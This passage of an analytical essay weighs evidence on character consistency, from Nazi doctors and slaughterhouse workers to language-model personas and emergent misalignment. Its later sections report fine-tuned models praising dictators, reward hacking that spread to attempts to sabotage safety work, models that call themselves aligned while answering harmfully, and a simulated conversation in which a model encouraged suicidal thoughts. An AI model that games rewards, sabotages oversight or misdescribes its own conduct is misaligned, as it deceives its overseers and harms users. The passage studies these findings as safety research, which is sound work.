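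Some doctors may have had no inner conflict to resolve. *In the Name of Humanity* (De Leeuw, 2020) examines the more than 250 German doctors who experimented on human beings during the war. It argues that Lifton's theory of doubling doesn't apply to them because nothing indicates that they recognized ethical constraints against the experiments. A doctor who saw nothing wrong with the experiments would not have needed a second self to carry them out, so a decent private life alone is not evidence of doubling. Lifton's account could still be right about the doctors who carried out selections, some of whom may have been more troubled.

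Critics have also worried that the theory excuses its subjects. The Los Angeles Times review mentions a warning to Lifton that psychological study risked replacing condemnation with "insights". Haw reports that another reviewer, Hugh Murray, accused Lifton of humanizing the doctors by blaming their crimes on doubling. This misrepresents Lifton, who says repeatedly that the doctors were responsible. But talking about two selves makes the mistake easy, because people can go from saying that the Auschwitz self did the killing to saying that the doctor did not, even though they are the same man.

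### People who see themselves differently in each role

In ordinary jobs, people who keep their roles apart may be better or worse off for it. In *The Divided Self* (1993), Eileen Donahue, Richard Robins, Brent Roberts and Oliver John had 96 college students describe their personalities in each of five roles: student, worker, friend, romantic partner, and son or daughter. They measured how much each student's descriptions differed from role to role. Large differences might be a sign of healthy specialization, in which people adapt to what each role requires, or of a fragmented self.

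Students who described themselves more differently from role to role tended to be more depressed and neurotic and to have lower self-esteem, which supported the fragmentation view. Donahue and her colleagues found a similar pattern among middle-aged women. Those who saw themselves as more divided had tended to be less well adjusted earlier in adulthood, so their unhappiness may have come first.

Part of this result may come from how the researchers measured division. They relied on correlations between a person's descriptions of herself in different roles. If s is the variation among her ratings that all her roles share, and n is the variation peculiar to each role, two descriptions will correlate at

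s / (s + n)

Suppose a cheerful woman gives herself very high ratings for good traits and very low ones for bad traits, so that s is 4, while a depressed woman gives herself middling ratings for everything, so that s is 1. Both change by the same amount from role to role, so n is 1 for each. The cheerful woman's descriptions will correlate at 0.8 and the depressed woman's at 0.5. The depressed woman will look more divided, although she changes no more than the cheerful woman.

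In 2006, Brendan Baird, Kimdy Le and Richard Lucas found that common measures of variability also reflected people's average ratings, and that much of the link with well-being disappeared once they allowed for this. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Wiebke Bleidorn and Christian Ködding still found that people with more divided self-descriptions were less well adjusted on average, but the strength of the link depended on the measure. These findings don't yet justify telling a lawyer that she will be happier if she behaves the same way in court and at home.

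These studies don't test MacIntyre's theory directly. His executives seemed unaware that their answers changed, so they might have described themselves as the same everywhere and scored low on division. People can also be well adjusted without having good character, and J, for example, might have been quite content.

### Slaughterhouses and local arrests

Slaughterhouses seem a good place to look for work that affects the rest of a person's life, because some employees kill animals all day and must get used to it. In *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates* (2009), Amy Fitzgerald, Linda Kalof and Thomas Dietz tested whether such work is connected with crime in the surrounding community. They used data from 1994 to 2002 on 581 nonmetropolitan counties in US states with "right-to-work" laws, which restrict compulsory union fees. Counties with more slaughterhouse employment had higher arrest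 rates overall and for violent crimes, rape and other sex offenses.

Any new factory may bring in young men and put pressure on housing, so Fitzgerald and her colleagues accounted for local conditions such as unemployment. They also compared slaughterhouses with other industries whose work is also repetitive and dangerous, including iron and steel forging and industrial laundries. They did not find the same increases for those industries, and suggested that the violence of slaughterhouse work might explain the difference.

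The comparison makes the suggestion more credible, but county data don't identify who committed the crimes. If a plant with 1,000 employees opens in a county and arrests rise from 400 a year to 420, the 20 extra arrests might all be of plant employees, or none might be. Arrests might also have risen because the plant's taxes paid for more police officers. Even if the extra offenders were employees, most people in a large plant cut and pack meat and never kill an animal, so low pay, injuries or high turnover might be to blame.

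Later research gives mixed support. Jacques (2015) also found higher total arrests and more arrests for rape in counties with slaughterhouses, but used only a single year of data, which makes it harder to separate the plants' effects from existing differences between counties. Slade and Alleyne (2023) reviewed 14 studies of slaughterhouse work and concluded that employees had more depression and anxiety. They found some evidence of a link with crime, particularly sexual offenses, but no support for a link with violent crime, which is what we would most expect if people who learned to kill at work became more violent elsewhere. To test that properly, researchers would need to follow individual workers from before they were hired and compare those who do the killing with those who pack the meat.

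## Do language models behave consistently from one context to another?

A language model's behavior changes a lot with its context, but much of the change is systematic, and several models have a default persona that ordinary requests reliably bring out. Temporal stability is hardly in doubt, because if a model's weights don't change, the same text will produce nearly the same next-word probabilities a year from now. Cross-situational consistency is much less certain, and researchers have tested it in ways that are easy to confuse.

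### Rewording, situation and persona

Suppose a company wants to know how blunt its model is, and shows it a weak business plan. It could change only the wording of its question, from "Is this plan any good?" to "What do you think of this plan?" It could change the situation by adding that the plan's author has just lost her job. Or it could assign the model a persona, with a system prompt that tells it to act as a ruthless investor.

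The meaning of a change in a model's bluntness depends on what caused it. If a trivial rewording of the prompt makes the model much gentler, its bluntness is unreliable. If the model becomes gentler because the author shares bad news, that may be tact. If the system prompt makes it harsher, the model is following an instruction, and we learn little about its default persona.

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, adapt a formula from personality psychology that helps to separate these effects:

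behavior = stable level + response to the situation + noise

Suppose we rate two models' bluntness from 0 to 10. Model A's stable level is 6 and model B's is 4. Both are two points blunter when reviewing code and two points gentler with a grieving user. Rewording a request moves either model's score up or down by one point.

| | Stable level | Reviewing code | With a grieving user |
|---|---|---|---|
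| Model A | 6 | 7 or 9 | 3 or 5 |
| Model B | 4 | 5 or 7 | 1 or 3 |

Model A is on average two points blunter than model B in each situation, which anyone choosing between them would want to know. This disposition may be hard to see because model A's scores range from 3 to 9. The variance of all the scores is 6, of which the situations contribute 4, the rewording 1 and the models' stable levels 1, so the stable levels account for only a sixth of the variation.

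Stable differences between people can also account for a small share of the variation in their behavior. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) puts that share at about 27 percent for the psychological traits people express in writing. To show that a model lacks dispositions, researchers would have to show not only that its behavior varies, but also that little difference between models remains once they average out the noise and compare models in the same situations.

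### Reordered questionnaires

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of noise, *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*. They tested 25 open models, whose weights anyone can download, with a procedure called PERSIST. The models rated from 1 to 5 how well 71 statements described them. The statements came from two questionnaires for people, one on the Big Five traits and one on manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. The researchers repeated the questionnaires with 250 random orderings of the statements and with 100 paraphrases of each statement. In most tests, they set the models to always give their most probable answer, so that random choice would not cause differences in the ratings.

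Reordering the statements shifted some trait scores substantially. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even in models with over 400 billion weights, the standard deviation of the answers to a single question was above 0.3. When models reasoned in writing before answering, their answers usually varied more. Rewriting statements to suit a language model, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", did not make the answers steadier.

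Tosato and colleagues' suggestion that current models may lack the foundations for genuine behavioral consistency is too strong for the largest models. If a model rates a statement 4 in nine out of ten orderings and 5 in the tenth, the standard deviation is 0.3, and we would call a person who did the same fairly steady. Each trait score also averages about nine statements, so some of the noise should cancel, unless an ordering shifts all the answers in the same direction.

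The models answered one question at a time, and the order of the questions mattered only when they could see their previous answers. Some of what looks like noise may therefore be a response to the conversation so far. Seeing the earlier questions and answers made responses much more variable in models with under 50 billion weights, but steadier in the four larger models tested.

### Divorces, bars and foul smells

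Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, changed the situation rather than the wording. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b a Big Five questionnaire with a maximum score of 60 for each trait. Under neutral conditions, each model's scores hardly changed over five trials. They then told the models they were in one of six kinds of place, such as a bar or a workplace, or had been through one of six life events, such as marriage or losing a job.

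Some of the changes were large. After a "divorce", GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Claude's neuroticism rose by more than 14 points, and its agreeableness and conscientiousness each fell by more than 12. Yu and colleagues report that such shifts are often ten times as large as people's. That comparison is unreliable, because Claude's average coefficient for divorce in their table is only 0.07, which is hard to reconcile with the changes they describe.

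A steady baseline followed by a large shift suggests little noise and a strong response to the situation. But no model has been through a divorce, so a model told that it has can only answer as an imagined person would, and people who have just divorced may well describe themselves as anxious and withdrawn. The test is closer to assigning a persona than to observing how a model treats users in different circumstances.

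Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini inside AutoGen, a software framework that adds its own instructions to a model and has it work through tasks in steps. In several places its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points, compared with about 2 for GPT-4o-mini alone. Both setups used the same weights, so the text and software around a model can greatly affect how stable its answers are.

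In February 2026, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues came closer to the situationists' experiments with *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, which drew on research like Baron's study of shoppers near a fragrant bakery. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They placed these distractors before moral questions, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and calculated how likely each model was to choose the action that followed a moral rule.

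All four models tested were least likely to choose the moral action after unpleasant texts. The largest fall was in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant texts lowered its probability of choosing the moral action by an average of more than 30 percentage points compared with no added text. However, pleasant and neutral texts lowered it too, so much of the fall came from adding any text. Compared with neutral texts, the largest average fall in any model was a little over 10 points. Images had similar but much weaker effects.

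Shaw and colleagues also asked the models to judge other people's behavior. Unpleasant texts made the small models more disapproving, but the effects on GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, were generally not statistically significant. The most striking figures may therefore not apply to the models that most people use.

In one respect this is better evidence than the dime or bakery studies. Shaw and colleagues gave the same model the same scenario with and without the distraction, so they can show directly that its choices changed. But the models only chose between two lettered options in a hypothetical case, and they might act differently in a real task.

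The changes were not random. Instructing the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering reduced the effect, but its written reasoning still connected the distraction to the choice. In one case, the reasoning included the possibility that an untidy roommate had put the user in a bad mood. Shaw and colleagues suggest that a bad experience often excuses bad behavior in stories, so a model trained to continue stories may choose what a person in that mood would probably do. If so, the models were responding to a feature of the situation that should not matter morally.

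### One persona in four conversations

Models usually follow an assigned persona closely, at least on questionnaires. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5 out of 60 for extraversion when Yu and colleagues told it to be highly extraverted, and 20.9 when they told it to be introverted. After an imaginary divorce, the extraverted persona's score fell by 3.3 and the introverted one's rose by 0.7. We can't conclude much from this difference, because a score near the top of a scale has more room to fall.

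Conversations are a better test of whether a persona lasts. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave a model prompts that made it high or low in one of the Big Five traits. It then talked to a second model, with no assigned personality, in four settings:

- answering casual questions to get acquainted;
- disputing a refund with a seller;
- agreeing on which artworks to save from a fire;
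- comforting someone.

The same prompt had different effects in different settings. Personality differences were clearest when the models were getting acquainted or deciding about the artworks, and weaker in the refund dispute and the comforting conversation. In the refund dispute, highly agreeable models gave up more than 40 percent of the refund they had first demanded, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10 percent for most of the conversation. Highly extraverted models reached agreement about the artworks in 80 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for introverted ones. In the refund dispute, extraverted models reached agreement less often than introverted ones, at 10 percent compared with 20 percent. These agreement rates are all multiples of ten, so each group may have had as few as ten conversations, and a single conversation could account for the reversal.

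Han and colleagues interpret the results through Fleeson's Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as a distribution of behavior, and conclude that the models were adapting to each conversation rather than behaving inconsistently. That is reasonable for agreeableness, which made models more cooperative in both settings where they had to reach a decision. But because the prompts supplied the personalities, the study shows that a model can play the same character recognizably in different settings, not that it has traits of its own.

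### The Assistant Axis

The best evidence that something stable underlies a model's behavior comes from research on what happens inside models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which change from word to word while the model's weights stay the same. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues recorded the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) as they answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main ways the roles differed.

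In all three models, the largest difference was between roles such as reviewer or consultant and roles such as bard or ghost. The default persona was almost at the consultant end of this dimension and near the middle of the other main dimensions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the default persona minus those of the assigned roles. A model's position on this axis indicates how close it currently is to its default persona.

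The researchers then changed the activations directly to check whether the axis affects behavior. When they told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. When they also pushed its activations away from the default persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing the models toward the default persona made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful character.

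To find out whether ordinary conversations also move models along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other models play users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the default persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or questioned them about the nature of AI. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

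The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis during its next response, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position. Earlier turns still matter indirectly, since they shape what the user writes next. But a model that has drifted does not seem to have acquired a habit, and a request for a checklist might quickly bring back the default persona.

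A model's distance from its default persona also predicts some of its conduct. For example, the researchers assigned Qwen a role, asked it an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The further its first response was from the default persona, the more often it complied. Across their tests the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel that was about equally far from the default persona.

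Finally, Lu and colleagues kept Qwen's and Llama's activations from moving too far from their usual place on the axis. This cut harmful responses to prompts with harmful personas by nearly 60 percent, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. Training had evidently given these models a default persona that affects how they behave, but the researchers conclude that training "only loosely tethers" the models to it. In terms of the formula, the models have a stable level, but their response to certain conversations is strong enough to overwhelm it.

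### Representations of traits

In *From Representations to Behaviors* (July 2026), Zhang, Wang and Su looked for individual traits inside a single model with 8 billion weights. For each of the Big Five traits, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions. Each pair contained two reactions to the same situation, one showing a high level of the trait and the other a low level. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

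One feature was active for 347 of the 500 highly conscientious reactions and only 31 of the others. After the researchers thoroughly reworded the reactions, the figures were 349 and 20, so the feature evidently tracked meaning rather than particular words. The feature for openness was less selective. After rewording, it was active for 208 of the highly open reactions and 113 of the others. Strengthening or weakening the chosen features shifted the model's responses in the expected direction across a separate set of varied situations.

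This is evidence that the model represents traits as fairly general patterns, which can influence what it writes in many settings. If it represented conscientiousness separately in each situation, a single feature should not have worked so widely. But even a careless novelist needs a general idea of conscientiousness to write about conscientious people. Zhang and colleagues show that the model could express each trait when they intervened, but not how strongly it expresses the trait without intervention.

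### Do personality tests work on models?

Several of these studies rely on questionnaires designed for people. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) object that such tests don't measure anything equivalent to human personality in a model. They list six characteristics of personality traits: traits are internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, and they distinguish individuals from one another, influence behavior and summarize it usefully. After reviewing the research, Zierahn and colleagues conclude that models' test results don't fully meet any of the six.

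Some objections to giving language models personality tests are hard to answer. A statement such as "I leave my belongings around" makes no sense for a model, which has no belongings. Most models also give flattering answers, scoring high on agreeableness and conscientiousness and low on neuroticism, so the tests do little to distinguish one model from another.

Zierahn and colleagues' argument about consistency is weaker, because they count it against a model when its scores change after researchers assign it a persona. An actor's answers would also change if we asked her to respond as Lady Macbeth. People would fail a strict version of this test too, since Hartshorne and May's measures of children's honesty correlated only weakly. Zierahn and colleagues do allow that models may have other kinds of stable characteristics, such as how strictly they follow instructions.

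So far, language models' answers to questionnaires mostly don't predict their conduct. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports weak or absent links where research on humans suggests there should be some, for example between agreeableness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One possible explanation is that questionnaires designed for humans cover the wrong things for models.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 statements about things models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered the questionnaire 30 times. The answers formed five reliable scales, but a model could describe itself consistently and still be wrong. The scales' average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behavior was only 0.09, which is not clearly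 different from zero. The wordiness scale had the highest correlation, at 0.40.

Even when a model's answers match its behavior, the questionnaire may have caused the match. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares how 11 models behaved when they had answered a questionnaire in the same session and when they had not. Sycophancy almost completely reversed between the two conditions in Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Describing themselves as independent apparently made these models less sycophantic for the rest of the session, and the effect disappeared once the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. This resembles the effect Cohn and his colleagues claimed to have found in bankers, but it was much larger. Behavior on the other tasks was stable between sessions.

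These results equally weaken the arguments for and against models having dispositions. If questionnaire answers are weak evidence of conduct, the instability that Tosato and Yu found in those answers doesn't show that the models' conduct is equally unstable.

### Has anyone found an if-then signature in a model?

No study here clearly shows a repeatable if-then signature in a model. Suppose a third model has an average bluntness of 5, like the average of models A and B, but is gentle about code and blunt with grieving users. This pattern might be noise if it appeared once, but it would be a signature if it appeared every time. Harry and Feng's formula includes an added term for this kind of individual response.

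The drift that Lu and colleagues found is repeatable, but all three models share it, just as most children are more aggressive when teased.

In the distraction study, Llama 3.2 3B showed a hint of a signature, meaning a distinctive response to a situation. Averaged over hundreds of scenarios, pleasant texts tended to make the other models more likely to choose the moral action, but they made Llama less likely to choose it, in both clear-cut and difficult cases. However, every kind of text had this effect on Llama, so it may perform worse on longer prompts.

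*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether models behave consistently across contexts. It compares nine models' behavior on 20 dimensions when they make decisions in the first person, give advice and carry out tasks. The correlation between a model's profiles in two settings averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. Profiles were most alike between the two settings that involved giving advice (0.89) and less alike between first-person decisions and tasks (0.63).

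An average correlation of 0.76 suggests considerable consistency, but some of it may come from traits that all the models share. If all nine are very polite and rarely hostile, even two different models' profiles will correlate. The correlation also measures how much a model stays the same between settings, not the pattern of changes that makes up its signature.

Researchers could look for signatures by putting many models through the same varied situations and scoring each model against the average for each situation, as the summer camp researchers did with children. They could then check whether each model's pattern recurs in a second set of conversations. This would be much easier with models than with children, because researchers can start a model afresh as often as they like. Harry and Feng tried something similar with simulated people with assigned personas, and found almost no individual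 pattern in any of the systems they tested. But they compared characters played by a model, and differences between the models themselves might be easier to find.

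## Why can narrow training change a model's behavior everywhere?

Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples of one kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The spread is possible because a model uses the same weights for every request. Shared weights alone don't explain it, though, since fine-tuning on harmless examples also changes the weights and seldom makes a model malicious. The leading explanation is that bad examples change the model's default persona. There is good evidence for this, but the change is less consistent than the idea of a new character suggests.

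### Flawed code and praise for dictators

Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published their work in 2026. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. Afterward, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers to 8 selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent of answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance. *Overtrained, Not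 Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the team picked the eight afterward for "showcasing interesting behavior", so the 6 percent figure is a better guide to how far the behavior had spread.

The most informative part of the experiment was a control in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on nearly identical flawed code, but presented it as material for a security course, so that the user had a good reason to want it. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so learning to write flawed code can't have been enough to cause it.

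Costa and Vicente (2026) later used Betley's eight questions to compare versions of four large models trained on flawed code with versions trained on secure code, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. The table shows the average alignment scores.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
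| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores, so part of their decline came from fine-tuning itself. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore measure emergent misalignment as the gap in scores between the versions trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code. In Costa and Vicente's results, that gap ranges from 21 to 52 points.

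The effect of insecure code is much less dependable in smaller models. When Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, only 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned after insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the security-course version. Betley's team had found more misalignment after insecure code. Bad advice has a stronger effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 percent of the models' answers to Betley's questions were then misaligned, compared with less than half a percent after sound advice in the same fields.

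### Misconduct learned for a reward

Betley's team chose the bad examples, but a model can also discover bad behavior while developers train it by reward. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. A salesperson learns in roughly the same way when she finds she can meet her targets by misleading customers.

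In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on factual information about reward hacks, then rewarded them in realistic training settings where hacking was possible. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the models reliably learned to hack and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, such as attempting to sabotage safety work. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

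Two kinds of misconduct that appear together may have a common cause, such as the model's growing ability. MacDiarmid and colleagues have better evidence that the hacking itself caused the other misconduct. They reduced the spread with a form of inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts so that the bad behavior becomes acceptable in context. If growing ability were the whole explanation, changing the prompts shouldn't have helped much.

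### What kind of character would do this?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests why it matters whether someone asked for the flawed code. It proposes that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, because predicting what people write requires some grasp of what they want and believe. Later training refines one of these characters, the assistant. On this view, training the model to give a particular response makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

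A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the assistant could be either conscientious or malicious, and that the odds of its being malicious start at 1 to 999. Each training example changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(act if malicious) / P(act if conscientious)

Suppose a malicious programmer puts a security flaw in half of her programs, while a conscientious one does so by accident in 1 percent. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the probability starts at 0.1 percent, it rises to about 5 percent after one flawed program, 71 percent after two and 99 percent after three. But if a teacher asks for flawed code, both programmers will supply it, so the odds stay the same.

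Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child. Praise for bullying teaches the child to be a bully, but praise for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act. Their account also covers changes unrelated to morality. Models trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of states in the United States as 38, as if the assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

The calculation is only an analogy, since models don't explicitly weigh hypotheses during fine-tuning. It also leaves out other characters who might write flawed code, such as a careless programmer, whom we wouldn't expect to praise dictators. We can't use the persona account to predict how a model will change unless we know which characters the model associates with the training examples.

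If the account is right, a model generalizes as though global traits were common, because it has learned from human writing that people who do one kind of harm tend to do others. Situationists think we overestimate how consistent people are, and fiction may encourage the mistake, since villains in stories usually behave badly in every situation. A model could therefore have a more unified character than most of the people who wrote its training data.

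That is speculative, and a simpler explanation is possible. Hartshorne and May's correlations imply that one dishonest act reveals little about a child, but Betley's models were trained on thousands of flawed programs. Anyone who sabotaged thousands of programs in a row would be unusual, and we could reasonably suspect them of other misconduct.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior their account explains. They discuss several awkward cases, such as a model that says 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then immediately says it is correct. They attribute such behavior to the model's limited ability to portray its character. This may be true, but it makes the account harder to refute, because we can explain away almost any conflicting behavior as a poor portrayal of the character.

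### Personas inside the model

Researchers can test the account more directly by looking for personas in a model's activations, as did two 2025 studies described by Marks and colleagues. Miles Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that was active for quotations from morally questionable characters and became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the model more misaligned, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Runjin Chen and colleagues found patterns of activations, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as evil and sycophancy. System prompts and fine-tuning each changed how strongly these patterns appeared. This suggests that assigning a model a character and training it on that character's conduct can work through some of the same internal patterns.

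Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. One was normally active when users tried to get a model to drop its restrictions. Strengthening that feature alone produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time in Gemma 3 27B, whereas fine-tuning had produced them at most 35 percent of the time. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never produced misaligned answers, and only about a fifth of the features the researchers had selected as likely causes produced any.

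The successful features corresponded to more than one kind of villain. In Gemma 2, one led to megalomaniacal declarations and another to strict pronouncements about how men and women should behave. If the features represent personas, fine-tuning may strengthen a mixture of them.

The most direct test so far is Nadaf's, from July 2026. Nadaf first looked for a persona in a Qwen model that had not yet seen the bad examples. The model processed the same text twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the text was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences overlapped across four unrelated fields far more than they would by chance. Nadaf used them to define a persona subspace, a small set of directions in the activations.

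Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad examples while continually removing this subspace from its activations. None of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 percent without the intervention and 27.5 percent when Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same size. The persona subspace partly overlaps with the Assistant Axis, but the result was the same when Nadaf left out the overlapping part, which suggests that the intervention didn't work by disrupting the default persona.

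Adding the subspace to the model that had never seen the bad examples had the opposite effect. Misaligned answers rose from 0 to 45.4 percent as the addition grew stronger, and nearly all the responses were still coherent. A random addition produced no misalignment.

These results support the claim that narrow training draws on a persona the model can already represent. They don't show how to confine a bad habit to one setting, because the model that Nadaf protected didn't learn the habit. Its rate of following the bad examples in the field they came from fell from 90 percent to zero. The intervention may have prevented the model from representing any reckless character that could spread to other settings.

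Timing mattered too. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering questions, misalignment fell by just 36 percent. By then the model may have had other ways of producing the same behavior. The experiment used only one fairly small model, so the figures may not apply to larger ones.

Another of Vetter's results is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the persona account. The researchers searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but training on question-and-answer versions written by a model did change their behavior. One explanation is that only the question-and-answer versions showed the assistant itself acting like a villain. But these versions also differed in wording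 and format, so the villainy may not have caused the change.

### Models that describe themselves as aligned

If fine-tuning replaced the whole character, we would expect a harmful model to describe itself as harmful. In April 2026, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on six sets of bad examples and asked each version 350 questions, repeating every question ten times. They also had each version choose, over 150 trials, whether a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system fitted it better.

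| Training examples | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues say that the models in the first row have a coherent persona, because their descriptions of themselves match their conduct, and that the others have an inverted persona. The difference also appeared when the models had to pick out their own answers from pairs. The model trained on risky financial advice identified 99 percent of its very harmful answers. The one trained on insecure code identified only 14 percent of its very harmful answers but 97 percent of its harmless ones.

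This counts against the view that bad examples always produce the same villainous character. It counts less clearly against the persona account as a whole, since a deceitful character would also claim to be good. But if the account fits both a model that admits to being bad and one that denies it, self-descriptions can't test it. We already had reason to distrust self-descriptions, because models' answers to questionnaires mostly fail to predict their behavior. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some bad examples change what a model does without much changing how it describes itself. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the activation patterns for harmful behavior and for self-assessment were almost unrelated.

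The percentages in the table also make the models look more uniformly harmful than they are. Each is the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer out of ten, and the rate for a single answer was lower in every model. The same model could answer a question harmlessly one time and harmfully the next. Most answers from Betley's models weren't misaligned either, even on the eight selected questions.

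Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning on bad examples may also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had four models each play 100 characters and rate statements about morality from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave an extreme rating, 0 or 5, in 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code. All four models also became less consistent when they rated the same statement repeatedly as the same character.

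If training had changed only the assistant's character, a model should still have played a moderate person as well as before. The models' scores on a general knowledge test didn't clearly decline, so they hadn't simply become less capable. But by Costa and Vicente's measure, consistency fell by an average of 75 percent after training on insecure code and 60 percent after training on secure code. Some of what looks like a change of character may therefore be a general side effect of fine-tuning.

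### An explanation without personas

In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that talk of an evil persona is misleading. They proposed that fine-tuning affects a model's answers most when a question resembles the training examples. To test this, they took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training examples. They then fine-tuned the models and scored how harmful their answers were.

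The closer a prompt was to the training examples, the more harmful the answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of models and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. These figures overstate how well we could predict any one answer, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. Still, the pattern is regular enough to show that the harm spreads unevenly.

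They also changed the format of the training examples while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into a programming exercise in which the code contained the advice. Such changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. Betley's test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming exercises, which may be one reason bad advice has had a stronger effect than insecure code in many studies.

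Finally, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil in a system prompt. They reasoned that an evil character should be evil whatever the subject. In this comparison, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones. But the four models differed widely. In Olmo, the correlation was about the same for the evil prompt (−0.66) as for fine-tuning (−0.65).

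Similarity to the training examples explains where harmful behavior appears better than it explains why the behavior is harmful. Betley's models gave far more misaligned answers after training on flawed code that nobody requested than after training on flawed code for a security course. A question about dictators is presumably about as similar to one kind of code as to the other, so something about the meaning of the examples must matter as well as their similarity to the question.

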